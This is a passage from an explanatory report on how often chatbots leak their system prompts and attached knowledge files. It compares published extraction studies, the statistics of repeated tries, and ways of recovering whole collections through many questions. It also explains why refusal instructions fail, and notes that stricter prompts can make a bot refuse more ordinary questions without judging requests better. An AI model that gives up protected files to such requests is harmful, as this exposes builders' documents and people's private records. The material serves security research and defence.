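*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to show that a single try can understate the risk. In one example, a model that always chose the most likely next word failed to reproduce a passage from its training data. When the model chose among likely words at random, as chatbots commonly do, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the passage, so a user would need about six tries on average. Hayes and colleagues argue that one success may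 be enough, because people can often check a phone number or a credit card number elsewhere. But a user who gets three different lists of files from a chatbot may have no way to tell which is right.

Studies that allow different numbers of tries are hard to compare. In a jailbreaking study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, one method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 replies per request to choose from and the other had one. With 392 tries, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

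The effect also appears in tests of hosted bots. Qi, Zhang and colleagues extracted text from all 25 custom GPTs they tried, but only 17 disclosed it on the first request. Counting only first requests would have lowered the success rate from 100% to 68%.

#### Why tries may not be independent

Attempts on the same bot all run under the same settings. If the code tool is off, asking again won't turn it on, and if a refusal instruction stops one request, it may well stop a similar one. Attempts within one conversation also affect later ones, because earlier refusals and retrieved chunks stay in the context. Starting a new conversation clears that context but doesn't change the settings.

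The download test by Shen and colleagues shows how much the formula can overestimate the success of repeated requests. They obtained original files from 284 of 450 GPTs, or 63%. If every GPT had a 63% chance of releasing a file on each try, three tries would succeed on 95% of them. But 154 of the 450 had no code tool, so repeating the request could not have raised the rate above 66%.

The same average success rate can describe very different groups of bots. If every bot discloses its files 40% of the time, at least one of three independent tries will succeed on 78.4% of bots. If half the bots disclose their files 80% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 40%, but three tries will succeed at least once on only 49.6% of bots. For a given average, differences between bots always lower the share that disclose something at least once in repeated tries.

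A user can also adapt each request to the previous replies. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) proves that this can't raise the chance of success above what the formula gives, provided that *p* is the success rate of the best possible single request and no try has a higher one, whatever came before. A long conversation may break this condition, because text from earlier replies can make a later request more likely to succeed.

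### Out of which bots

The choice of bots can change a rate as much as the number of tries. The download flaw affected 96% of the tested GPTs that had both files and the code tool. Shen and colleagues estimate that it affected only about 52% of all GPTs with files and about 12% of all the GPTs in their data. Excluding bots that fail to respond can also raise a rate. Yan and colleagues obtained file text from the background traffic of 54% of the GPTs with files that they tested, but the figure would be 46% if it included those they could not test.

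To interpret a reported leak rate, readers need to know what the bots disclosed, how the researchers verified it, how many tries they allowed, and which bots they counted. For example, "80% of chatbots leak their files" could mean that four in five bots disclosed an original document at the first request, or that four in five of the bots with a code tool named some file within ten tries and nobody checked whether the file existed.

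## How often requests succeed on different platforms

Published success rates for getting files out of hosted bots range from 13% to 100%, and most are for custom GPTs. Soon after OpenAI launched custom GPTs, *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 made by OpenAI and 200 from an online directory. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2024) was a much larger survey that sent automated requests to the most-used custom GPTs. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) looked for leaked files as part of a wider security check. The newest test of custom GPTs' files appears to be *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, December 2025), which covered the bots at the top of the GPT Store's lists.

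The table lists these results alongside those of researchers whose methods are described earlier. Results marked "history" come from tests run before 2025, when custom GPTs used older models.

| Date | Study | Platform | Sample | What counted | Tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (history) | Yu and colleagues | Custom GPTs | 24 bots with files | Text or a copy of a file | Up to 3 | 24 (100%) |
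| February 2024 (history) | Zhang and colleagues | Custom GPTs | 2,638 bots with files | File names | 1 | 2,322 (88%) |
| February 2024 (history) | Zhang and colleagues | Custom GPTs | The same 2,638 bots | File contents | 1 | 335 (13%) |
| March 2024 (history) | Qi, Zhang and colleagues | Custom GPTs | 25 bots with files | Text from files | Up to 2 | 25 (100%) |
| Spring 2024 (history) | Su and colleagues | Custom GPTs | 1,000 bots, unknown number with files | A leak of knowledge files | Unclear | 412 (41%) |
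| Published April 2025 | Yan and colleagues | Custom GPTs | 1,331 bots listed as having files, 1,142 with usable data | Any reply except a refusal or a denial of having files | 1 request in plain language | 813 (61% of those listed, 71% of those with data) |
| Published April 2025 | Yan and colleagues | Custom GPTs | The same bots | The same | 1 computer command | 885 (66% or 77%) |
| Published 2025 | Shen and colleagues | Poe | Test bots with four files | Disclosure in a reply | Unclear | Summarised the files |
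| Published 2025 | Shen and colleagues | FlowGPT | Test bots with four files | Disclosure in a reply | Unclear | Refused |
| December 2025 | Wu and colleagues | Custom GPTs | 24 files in five bots | Details of the files | Unclear | 24 files (100%) |
| 2026 | Yang and colleagues | Six platforms | 1,200 applications | System prompts, not files | 10 per request | 1,064 (89%), from 81.0% to 93.5% by platform |

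### Names and contents

The sharpest contrast in the table is between getting file names and getting file contents from the same set of bots. Of the 10,000 custom GPTs that Zhang and colleagues selected, 7,706 were still public, and 2,638 of those had files. One request for a list of files with links produced names from 88% of them, but the researchers obtained the contents from only 13%.

The low figure is weak evidence of whether the bots would disclose text, because the models had mostly complied and OpenAI's check on downloads stopped the researchers from getting the files. Asking for a passage in the chat would have avoided the download service. A month later, Qi, Zhang and colleagues got text that way from all 25 bots they tried, at about 750 words per request.

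Yu and colleagues also obtained file contents from every bot that had files. The 10 bots without a code tool printed text in the chat, and the 14 with one supplied converted versions of the files for download. Either OpenAI had not yet added its check on downloads or the check did not cover converted versions.

An OpenAI interface gave the researchers the names and sizes of the attached files before they asked the bots anything, so each request could specify a file. Most users would lack this advantage, and OpenAI had restricted the interface by the time the paper appeared. A perfect score does not mean that every bot disclosed everything it held. In one printed example, the bot explains that the file is long and offers only the first 50 lines.

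The personnel office therefore can't use a rate that counts only file names to estimate how likely employees are to obtain the text of the notes on disciplinary cases.

### How the researchers asked

Few of the rates show how often a casual user would succeed by asking a simple question once. Qi, Zhang and colleagues first tried the request that had worked on models in their laboratory, but custom GPTs either returned nothing or refused. They then studied how custom GPTs search their files and wrote a new request to fit that process. All 25 successes in the table came from the new request. The paper gives no count for the original request, so the success rate of a simple request on those 25 bots is unknown.

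The result is more worrying because the researchers picked bots from fields such as law, finance, medicine and computer security, where builders have more reason than most to attach sensitive documents. However, they do not report how many of the 25 builders had tried to prevent disclosure.

Yan and colleagues come closer to measuring ordinary requests. Their software sent each bot one request in plain language and one written as a computer command, both chosen at random from a prepared collection. The plain requests drew 4,565 file names or other details from 813 bots, and the commands drew 5,306 from 885. The scoring was equally loose for both kinds of request, since an invented list counted as a leak.

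Commands worked more often overall, but plain-language requests worked more often on lifestyle and image-making bots. Among lifestyle bots, 118 disclosed something in reply to a plain request and 103 in reply to a command. Among image-making bots, the figures were 79 and 77. So at least 15 lifestyle bots and two image-making bots must have answered the plain request but not the command.

At least 902 of the 1,142 bots that returned usable data (79%) disclosed something in at least one of the two attempts, compared with 71% for a single plain request. This minimum is the sum of the larger of the two counts in each category. If the attempts had been independent, the share would have been about 94%, but the published totals don't show how many bots answered both.

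### Which bots the rates count

The 41% that Su and colleagues report looks low compared with the other figures for custom GPTs. They chose their 1,000 bots partly for their ability to analyse data, run code and handle files, but a bot with these functions may have no knowledge files. A spreadsheet assistant, for instance, can work entirely on files its users upload.

The paper does not report how many bots had knowledge files, so readers cannot calculate what share of those bots disclosed them. If all 412 leaks were real, at least 412 bots had files, and the rate among bots with files could be anything from 41% to 100%. For example, it would be 50% if 824 bots had files.

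Su and colleagues attribute the failures to a Code Interpreter setting that stopped users from running code. This is hard to reconcile with the later finding that original files leaked only from bots that had the tool. The simplest explanation is that many of the resistant bots had the tool turned off, while others had no files attached and would have passed the test whatever their builders had done.

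#### The 189 missing bots

Yan and colleagues give the number of bots with files, but their published percentages understate how often the requests worked because some bots returned no usable data. A third-party directory listed 1,331 of their bots as having a knowledge base, and 189 returned nothing usable. Most of the 189 would not open, probably because the directory had the wrong identifiers or the builders had made the bots private.

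That leaves 1,142 bots. The paper still divides by 1,331, which treats the 189 missing bots as if they had kept their files secret. Dividing the 813 successes by 1,142 gives 71%, not the published 61%. The same correction raises the rate for computer commands from 66% to 77%.

The 71% estimate applies to all 1,331 bots only if the missing ones would have behaved like the others. The rate would be 61% if none of the missing bots had disclosed anything and 75% if all of them had. In either case, the software would have scored answers from most of the bots as leaks.

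#### The writing bots

Only 5 of the 130 writing bots (3.85%) disclosed anything in reply to a plain request. In every other category the published rate was above 50%, and in education and programming it was above 70%. Yan and colleagues describe the writing bots as the best performers but do not explain the result.

Better instructions from builders are unlikely to be the cause. A refusal could not affect the background traffic, yet that traffic also contained files for only 4 of the 130 writing bots.

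Missing data would explain both low figures. The paper does not break down the 189 missing bots by category. If 123 of them were writing bots, only seven would have been left to test, and five disclosures out of seven would match the average of 71%. A faulty batch of identifiers in the directory could have caused this. The directory might also have listed files for writing bots that had none. The original data would be needed to tell which explanation, if either, is correct.

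In the later study by Wu and colleagues, 8 of the 12 leading writing bots revealed their system prompts in reply to a basic request, compared with 77 of all 96 bots. The test concerned system prompts rather than attached documents, and the group of writing bots was small, but the result does not support the idea that their builders have found a defence that others lack.

Excluding the writing category raises the published rate for plain requests from 61% to 67% (808 of 1,201 bots). Calculating a corrected rate for the remaining seven categories would require knowing which categories the missing bots belong to.

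### Perfect scores from small samples

All three perfect scores in the table come from small samples. Even if only 88% of custom GPTs with files had been vulnerable to the requests that Yu and colleagues used, a random sample of 24 would have produced 24 successes about one time in 20. The same reasoning applies to the 25 bots that Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested. Both results are good evidence that most bots at the time were vulnerable to a skilled questioner, but not that all of them were.

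The December 2025 result is weaker evidence than 24 independent files would be, because the files came from only five bots. Grimoire had 17 of them, Wolfram had four, and the other three bots had one each. Files in the same bot share a system prompt, a model and a set of tools, so once Grimoire had disclosed one file, it was likely to disclose the other 16. It is safer to treat the result as five bots out of five, which could happen by chance even if the true rate were 60% or 70%.

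Those five were also an unusual group. Wu and colleagues identified them by searching the system prompts of 96 leading GPTs for references to files. Only 5% of the bots qualified, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found files in 34% of the popular bots they could reach. The top 96 may have relied less on files, but the search would also have missed any bot whose builder attached a document without mentioning it in the system prompt.

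It is also unclear how much the five bots disclosed. The researchers asked for details of each bot's tools and knowledge files, and counted a success when the bot produced the content they had asked for. Details of a file can mean anything from a one-line description to the full text. The researchers say they obtained the files' contents and print an example from one of Grimoire's files, but they do not report what share of each file appeared in the replies.

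### Changes over time

The tests in the table differ too much to show that bots became more secretive between 2023 and 2025 and then became open again, though the results might give that impression. A perfect score after three tries with the file names known in advance can't be compared with 71% after one try without them.

The publication dates also make some of the evidence look newer than it is. Yan and colleagues presented their paper in April 2025, so they probably ran their tests in 2024. A background message that Shen and colleagues reproduce is timestamped December 2024. Wu and colleagues ran the only test in the table that clearly involved custom GPTs with access to GPT-5. There appears to be no published 2026 test of custom GPTs' files, and there may never be one because OpenAI is retiring the product.

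Only Zhang and colleagues repeated the same measurement over time, testing requests for system prompts on the 500 most popular GPTs every week from March to August 2024. The success rate fell by more than 10% at the start of this period, which they thought might be because the builders of popular bots had improved their protection. It then rose unexpectedly in mid-April. Because the rate recovered within weeks, the drop is poor evidence of lasting improvement, and the results are not direct evidence about files.

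Two groups asked for system prompts in nearly the same way, which allows a rough comparison over a longer period. The first request succeeded on 87% of 7,706 GPTs in February 2024 and on 80% of 96 in the December 2025 study. With only 96 bots, the second figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the true rate may not have changed.

### Poe and FlowGPT

The only direct comparison of how bots on other platforms respond to requests for files is very small, and comes from test bots that Shen and colleagues built on Poe and FlowGPT. When asked to list its files, the Poe bot summarised them. The FlowGPT bot refused every request to disclose anything about its files.

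The test bots did behave differently, but the platforms may not be the reason. Poe offers models from several companies, and a Poe bot built on another model might have refused. The FlowGPT bot's refusals could have come from its model, from instructions added by the platform, or from a search that returned nothing useful. The test did not vary these conditions, so it can't show which mattered.

A refusal would also have protected the files less on Poe than on FlowGPT. Poe users could still see much of the same text by clicking the button for viewing sources, whereas the researchers found no other way to get the files on FlowGPT.

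### System prompts on six platforms

The broadest comparison of platforms tested whether applications would reveal their system prompts, rather than their attached documents. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. On each platform, they selected applications that varied in popularity, function and category.

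The researchers collected requests from public security projects and sent each one to each application ten times. Builders do not publish their system prompts, so the researchers had no originals to compare the replies with. When they could find a builder's contact details, they asked the builder to confirm the result. Otherwise, they counted a prompt as leaked only if the same content appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers who read the records separately agreed that it had leaked.

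Requiring at least seven successes in ten tries is much stricter than requiring only one. A request that works half the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it would succeed seven or more times only about 17% of the time. But the researchers tried many different requests, and an application counted as leaking if any one of them worked reliably.

| Platform | Applications that leaked, out of 200 | Rate |
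|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |

In total, 1,064 applications (88.7%) leaked. With 200 applications per platform, the margin of error is four or five points for most platforms. The gap between D and F is too large to be due to chance, but A, B, C and F could easily have the same true rate. Yang and colleagues replaced the platforms' names with letters for ethical reasons, so a builder can't use the results to choose between, say, Poe and Coze.

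None of these figures measures how often requests obtain files. The model always has the system prompt in its context, but it usually gets text from a file only after a search, and many applications have no files to search. The earlier studies of custom GPTs show that one rate can't be reliably estimated from the other. Zhang and colleagues obtained system prompts from 90% of bots, file names from 88% of those with files, and file contents from 13%. Su and colleagues obtained prompts from 92% of bots and files from 41%, though some of the bots may have had no files, which would lower the second figure.

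The study's one finding about documents is that 4.7% of the leaked prompts contained knowledge-base content. These came from about 50 applications, or roughly 4% of the full sample. This is not the share of applications that would disclose their files on request, because the study looked for prompts and does not report how many of the 1,200 applications had a knowledge base.

Still, those 50 or so cases are useful to builders. A builder might paste part of a document into the system prompt so that the model always reads it instead of having to search for it. Requests for the system prompt can then reveal that text, and such requests succeeded on more than four in five applications on these six platforms.

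An even larger study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), covers 14,904 custom GPTs and reports that 92.90% leaked their system prompts. This adds to the evidence that custom GPTs usually leak their instructions, but the rate again does not include knowledge files.

### Platforms without a published rate

There appears to be no published measurement of how often requests extract attached files from Gemini Gems, Claude Projects, NotebookLM or Copilot Studio. For two of these products, the reason is that they don't try to hide the files from people with ordinary access.

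A Gem is a customised version of Google's Gemini chatbot. According to Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps*, anyone with access to a Gem, even at the lowest permission level, can view its instructions and uploaded files. Builders can share a Gem with named people, their organisation or the public, and Google advises them not to share it with anyone who shouldn't see the files. An extraction rate would mean little for Gems, since users can open the files directly.

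Projects in Anthropic's Claude follow a similar rule. Members with "Can view" permission can see a project's knowledge and instructions and chat within it. If the personnel office put its staff handbook in a shared project, employees with that permission could read the notes on disciplinary cases without asking the model for them. The office would at least know this from the permission settings before inviting anyone.

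NotebookLM, which answers questions about a chosen set of documents, offers a way to hide them. *NotebookLM notebooks can now be shared publicly via links* (9to5Google, June 2025) reported that owners could open notebooks to anyone with a link and that paying subscribers could already share a "Chat-only" version. A reply in the Google forum thread *Allow in NotebookLM Studio the opportunity to share Studio item* also describes a choice between "full" and "chat" modes. Google's help pages, such as *Use public notebooks and featured notebooks in Gemini Notebook*, now call the product Gemini Notebook.

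The owner of a chat-only NotebookLM notebook is in much the same position as the builder of a custom GPT. Visitors can ask about the documents but can't open them, so the owner may assume the text is private. A measured extraction rate would help owners judge that assumption. The rates for custom GPTs aren't a substitute, because NotebookLM uses different models and software and may normally quote from its sources.

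Security researchers have demonstrated data leaks from agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to make agents for their staff and customers, but apparently no one has published a success rate. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an agent that disclosed the names of its knowledge sources and then a complete file of customer records. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) adds that the agent was Zenity's replica of a well-known example built by the consulting firm McKinsey. The records therefore did not come from McKinsey's own system. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) describes another agent that leaked credit card data.

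These cases show that a Copilot Studio agent can disclose confidential records, but they give almost no information about how many do. Security companies publish the demonstrations that work, and an agent built for a demonstration may have weaker settings than one a careful company runs for its customers. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to choose a sample of agents before knowing how they would respond, and count the ones that disclosed nothing.

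Ongoing laboratory research does not fill these gaps. *SNAPRAG* (2026) presents a way of extracting text from RAG systems with fewer resources, but it deliberately avoids commercial products and private data. Its targets were purpose-built from various models, search methods and document collections, including a knowledge base of 1,000 passages. Success rates are hard to compare even between laboratory studies because, as Qi, Sahu and colleagues point out, earlier researchers built their knowledge bases in different ways and used different measures of success.

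## Recovering a large collection through many questions

In most tests on hosted bots, a bot counted as leaking once it disclosed a single file name or passage. Extracting a whole knowledge base takes many more questions. For example, the staff-handbook bot retrieves only four of its 1,000 chunks for each question.

In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems. They treat leakage of the stored collection and leakage of retrieved chunks as separate risks, because the two arise at different points in the system and need different protection. Few of the papers stated which kind of leakage their work was meant to prevent. A user who can only ask questions can recover the collection only through the retrieved chunks, a few at a time.

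Two quantities determine how fast the collection leaks. Coverage is the share of the knowledge base that the search retrieves over a series of questions. The reproduction rate is the share of the retrieved text that the model repeats in its replies. A chunk reaches the user only if the search finds it and the model repeats it, so the share of the knowledge base that leaks is roughly the coverage multiplied by the reproduction rate.

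### The arithmetic for the staff-handbook bot

Suppose an employee asks the bot 100 questions and each time gets it to repeat the passages it found. At four chunks per question, the search returns at most 400 of the 1,000 chunks. Earlier questions will already have retrieved some of these. If 60% are new, the questions retrieve 240 different chunks, and coverage is 24%. If the model repeats 90% of those, the employee ends up with 216 chunks, or 21.6% of the knowledge base.

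The loss is small if either factor is low. If the employee asks about paternity leave in 100 different ways, the search may keep returning the same four chunks, and even a model that repeats everything it receives can disclose only those four. If the questions range widely but the model repeats only 5% of what it receives, the loss is 12 chunks.

The true number could be slightly higher than 216, though never above 240, because the model may have repeated chunks it had left out before when they came up again in the 160 retrievals that brought up nothing new. The 216 chunks may also contain less distinct text than their number suggests, because many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap to avoid separating a sentence from its context. Qi, Sahu and colleagues compared three ways of storing the same documents and recovered the least from fixed-length chunks with a 20% overlap, which they attribute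 partly to the repeated text.

The platform or the builder chooses how many chunks are retrieved per question. Raising the number from four to eight gives the model more material for its answers, but it also doubles the maximum that 100 questions can retrieve, from 400 chunks to 800. The model may copy the extra text too. When Qi, Zhang and colleagues gave a small open model more chunks at once, or longer ones, it copied more.

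The overall percentage doesn't show which chunks leaked. If the notes on disciplinary cases fill 50 of the 1,000 chunks, 13 well-aimed questions could retrieve all of them, even though that is only 5% of the knowledge base. The percentage is a good measure of the risk from a competitor who wants to copy the entire bot, but a poor measure of the risk to an employee whose case is in the notes.

### Diminishing returns

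If each question retrieved four chunks with no repeats, 250 questions would retrieve all 1,000. Repeats make the real number much higher. If the four chunks were chosen at random each time, the user would have seen about half of the collection after 173 questions, 90% after 575 and 99% after about 1,150. Each further question adds fewer new chunks as the user sees more of the collection.

The last chunks are usually even harder to reach because searches don't return chunks at random. A general passage about who to contact in the personnel office may match dozens of questions, while a note on mileage rates for motorcycles may match only one.

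*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by running one extraction method for 6,000 queries. The first 1,000 queries covered 47.0% of the collection, and the first 3,000 covered 72.9%. The last 1,000 added only 1.5 percentage points, for a total of 83.7%, leaving about one document in six unrecovered.

### Tests with 200 queries

The long run supplemented a larger experiment in LeakDojo, a test system that lets researchers change the model, the documents, the search or the requests while keeping everything else the same. Zhang, Dong and colleagues ran six published extraction methods against fourteen models, the newest from late 2025. The four document collections were scientific texts, medical texts, financial texts, and the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers tested eight of the models on just the medical texts, so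 only the other six can be compared across collections.

Each method had 200 queries, and each query retrieved up to five documents, so a method could recover at most 1,000 documents. A document counted as leaked if more than half of its words appeared in the reply in their original order. Models that copied any of a document tended to copy nearly all of it, so a stricter standard usually made little difference. But for one method used on the emails with OpenAI's o4-mini, requiring 90% of the words instead of half lowered the measured loss from 20.7% to 12.0%.

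#### Multiplying the two factors

For each test, the researchers measured how many different documents the search returned, as a share of the possible 1,000, and how often the model copied at least one document in its reply. Multiplying these two figures gave a result close to the share of documents that leaked.

To check this, they paired the questions from each of the six methods with the request to copy from each of the six, and tested all 36 pairs on the scientific texts with one model. In their published figures, the product is within three percentage points of the measured loss for 33 of the 36 pairs.

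The largest gap is ten points. In that test, the search returned 37.9% of the possible maximum and the model copied something in 98.5% of its replies. Multiplying these gives 37.3%, but only 27.3% leaked, probably because a reply counted as a success if the model copied just one of the five documents. The 98.5% figure is therefore a looser measure than the reproduction rate, which would also have accounted for the documents the model left out.

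A single leak rate combines which documents the search finds with how much of them the bot repeats, and this result helps builders tell the two apart. Switching to another model may change how much the bot repeats, but the search will find much the same documents. With one method, the search returned between 83% and 87% of the possible maximum from the Enron emails whichever of the six main models wrote the replies, but the share of replies in which the model copied a document ranged from 0.2% to 88.5%.

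Coverage also depends on how the product searches, even when the model stays the same. Some products rewrite a user's question in several ways before searching, so that a badly worded question still finds the right passage. In the LeakDojo tests, this raised average coverage and narrowed the differences between methods, because it helped the weaker questions most. A feature that improves answers for ordinary users can therefore make the documents easier to collect.

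#### The same emails with different models

One method recovered 88.3% of the possible maximum from the Enron emails when the model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 6.8% when it was DeepSeek-V3. The gap arose mainly because Gemini copied text in every reply and DeepSeek in only 12% of them. The search accounts for little of it, since it returned 88.4% of the maximum with Gemini and 75.4% with DeepSeek.

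A different method recovered 64.4% of the maximum from DeepSeek-V3 with the same emails, so this result doesn't show that the model keeps documents safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern. The first method recovered 83.2% and the second 3.3%. A low figure shows only how one model responded to one form of request, so a builder who tests a bot with a single method could easily misjudge how safe it is. Across all the tests, models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more.

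### What size does to the risk

A loss of 88.3% sounds like nearly the whole Enron archive, but it is a share of the 1,000 emails that 200 queries could return. The archive has 577,401 emails, so the method recovered about 883 of them, or 0.15%. The same method and model produced these results on the four collections:

| Collection | Documents | Recovered, out of a possible 1,000 | Share of the whole collection |
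|---|---|---|---|
| Medical texts | 3,633 | 501 | 13.8% |
| Scientific texts | 5,183 | 525 | 10.1% |
| Financial texts | 57,638 | 649 | 1.1% |
| Enron emails | 577,401 | 883 | 0.15% |

The method recovered more documents from larger collections, but a smaller share of the total. The share falls because 200 queries can return at most 1,000 documents, whatever the collection's size. The number recovered probably rises because queries to a larger collection are less likely to return the same document twice. The subject matter may contribute too, since a company's emails cover more topics than a set of medical texts.

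An older test of custom GPTs shows the same pattern. In early 2024, Qi, Zhang and colleagues sent 100 queries to a GPT based on the seven Harry Potter novels and recovered 41.73% of the first novel's 77,000 words. They then sent 100 queries to a GPT they had built from recent Wikipedia articles and recovered 3.22% of its 1,569,000 words. This was a much smaller percentage but more text, about 50,500 words compared with about 32,000.

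The second percentage could not have been high. The researchers got about 750 words per query from other GPTs, and at that rate 100 queries return at most 75,000 words, which is 97% of the novel but less than 5% of the Wikipedia collection.

The two tests differed in more than size. The questions about the novel drew on knowledge of its chapters, while those about the articles assumed no knowledge of what the GPT held. The model may also have reproduced some of the novel from its training data. Both results describe past behavior, but 100 replies can still contain only a limited amount of text.

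A large collection is therefore hard to copy in full, but its individual documents are no safer. A publisher whose database is valuable because it is complete loses little if a stranger gets 0.15% of it, but a hospital that exposed 883 patients' records would have a serious breach, even if it held half a million others.

Small collections lack even this protection. A bot with 20 chunks could return all of them in five questions. Some platforms, such as OpenAI's Enterprise product, put short files directly in the context. Coverage is then 100% before the user's first question, and how much the user can recover depends only on the reproduction rate.

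Later methods need fewer queries. The method in *SNAPRAG* recovered half of a 1,000-document knowledge base with 208 to 997 queries, up to 6.77 times fewer than an earlier method needed.

### Ordinary questions

A user can also collect a bot's content without asking it to copy anything. In the earlier example, someone could learn all 150 rules of the leave policy by asking about each one. The questions don't have to mention a file, so an instruction not to reveal files gives the bot no reason to refuse them.

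Asking ordinary questions is usually slower than getting the bot to copy, because an answer rarely uses everything the search found. Suppose each answer draws on only one of its four chunks and 60% of the chunks used are new. Then 100 ordinary questions disclose the content of 60 chunks, compared with 216 when the bot copies. But the questions look like normal use, so the personnel office will find it harder to notice or block them.

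Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Leaks*, present a way to extract knowledge through harmless-looking questions, noting that earlier methods typically relied on malicious input. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, tested another such method on four collections of 1,000 documents each, two medical, one scientific and one of patient-doctor conversations. They paired each collection with four models and asked up to 1,000 questions, which retrieved 66.8% of the documents on average.

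The models' safety training did not prevent this. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, coverage was between 46.5% and 79.9%, depending on the collection. A method that openly asked the same model to copy its documents recovered nothing.

The 66.8% measures coverage and overstates how much users of such a bot would learn. Each question retrieved ten documents, and Yao and colleagues counted all ten unless the model refused to answer, even if the reply used only one. The figure is also less impressive than it looks because the collection was so small. A thousand questions produced 10,000 retrievals, enough to return every document ten times, yet a third of the documents never came up.

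Coverage depended heavily on the collection, even though all four were the same size. With one model, reaching 70% coverage took 4,040 questions for a set of papers on COVID-19, but between 568 and 1,163 for the other three collections. Replacing the software that computes embeddings raised coverage of the COVID-19 papers after 1,000 questions from 49.4% to 76.5%. A builder therefore can't work out the risk from the number of documents alone. Cost isn't much of an obstacle. At $20 per 1,000 requests, the price the researchers cite for one commercial search service, 4,040 questions would cost about $81.

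#### How much the answers disclose

Measures of copying miss nearly all of this disclosure. *SNAPRAG* tests the same method on five knowledge bases, where the questions reached between 38.4% and 84.1% of the documents. The user recovered at most 1.0% by a standard that required a close match in wording. The amount actually disclosed lies between these figures, because an answer can reveal a document's main point without repeating any of its sentences.

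Yao and colleagues tested how useful the answers were by building a second bot from them. They asked both bots about 2,000 standard test questions for each of three collections. The second bot answered between 38% and 53% of the questions and declined the rest. Its answers scored between 0.59 and 0.70 for similarity in meaning to the original bot's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These scores don't show how many of the answers were correct.

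This copy contained nothing useful for about half the questions, so a competitor could not have used it to replace the original. But it was built entirely from the original's replies to ordinary questions, and a partial copy is enough for some purposes. A rival consultancy might want only the ten methods that clients ask about most, and ordinary questions would probably recover those first.

Paraphrasing does hold back some kinds of information. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that ordinary-looking questions leaked much less sensitive text than requests to copy, because the models reworded what they had retrieved. An answer about how the company handles a second written warning may well leave out the name of the employee in the example, but it is less likely to leave out the procedure, which is what the user asked about.

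## Why a model told to refuse may still disclose

A refusal instruction tells the model to withhold text that the software has already given it, while the rest of the system prompt tells it to answer questions from the same text. The argument that such an instruction will sometimes fail has five premises:

1. The model can read the protected text.
2. The refusal instruction is itself text, which the model weighs against the user's request.
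3. A user can word the same aim in countless ways.
4. The model's replies vary between tries, so one refusal doesn't guarantee the next.
5. The builder wants the bot to use the protected text to help people.

A refusal instruction can therefore make disclosure rarer but can't rule it out. The argument depends most on the model having the text, since a model can't disclose a passage it never received. The other premises explain why a model that has the text might release it, and the conclusion can still hold if one of them is weak.

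### The model has the text

When an employee asks the staff-handbook bot about final warnings, the search may return chunks from the notes on disciplinary cases. Once these are in the model's context, they stay hidden from the employee only if the model follows its instruction to refuse.

In LeakDojo, Zhang and colleagues tested a setup in which a second model condensed the retrieved passages before passing them to the model that writes the replies. The reply-writing model never received the original passages, and much less text leaked. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which counted matching words and would have missed facts leaked in different words.

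### The refusal instruction is also text

Unlike an access control, a refusal instruction has no software enforcing it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) explains that the model's design gives every token in the context the same privilege, whether it comes from the builder, the user or a retrieved document. Any tendency to obey the builder over the user has to come from training.

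Training also creates the tendency to obey the user. A language model first learns only to continue text, and a later stage, instruction tuning, teaches it to carry out requests. Qi and colleagues tested four open models before and after instruction tuning by asking each to copy the passages that a search had placed in its context. Tuning raised the overlap between the replies and the passages by an average of 65.76 points on the 100-point ROUGE-L scale. The tuned versions averaged about 81 in the study's main test, which implies an average of about 15 for the untuned ones.

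This 2024 result shows where the ability to disclose on request comes from, but not which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. The models received the passages and the request but no instruction to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues' LeakDojo study found a similar pattern in newer models. Models that scored higher on IFEval copied retrieved text more often. IFEval tests how well models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The correlation was 0.578, so instruction-following statistically accounts for about a third of the variation in copying between models. A correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the two were unrelated. With so few models, size or age could explain some of the relationship.

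The ability to follow instructions should also help a model follow the builder's instruction to refuse, so a capable model will not necessarily disclose its files. But a user's request for the files is also an instruction, and the same ability may lead the model to follow that one instead.

#### More refusals without better judgement

A stricter system prompt can make a bot look safer without making it better at recognising which requests to refuse. Suppose a bot refuses 80% of requests to disclose its files and wrongly refuses 10% of ordinary questions. After the builder adds a stricter instruction, the bot refuses 90% of the disclosure requests but also 20% of the ordinary questions.

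Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It measures how well the bot tells the two kinds of request apart by *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of requests it should refuse that it does refuse, *F* is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses by mistake, and *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the centre of a bell curve. The bot scores 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 before the change and 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 after it, so it has become more likely to refuse both kinds of request without getting better at telling them apart.

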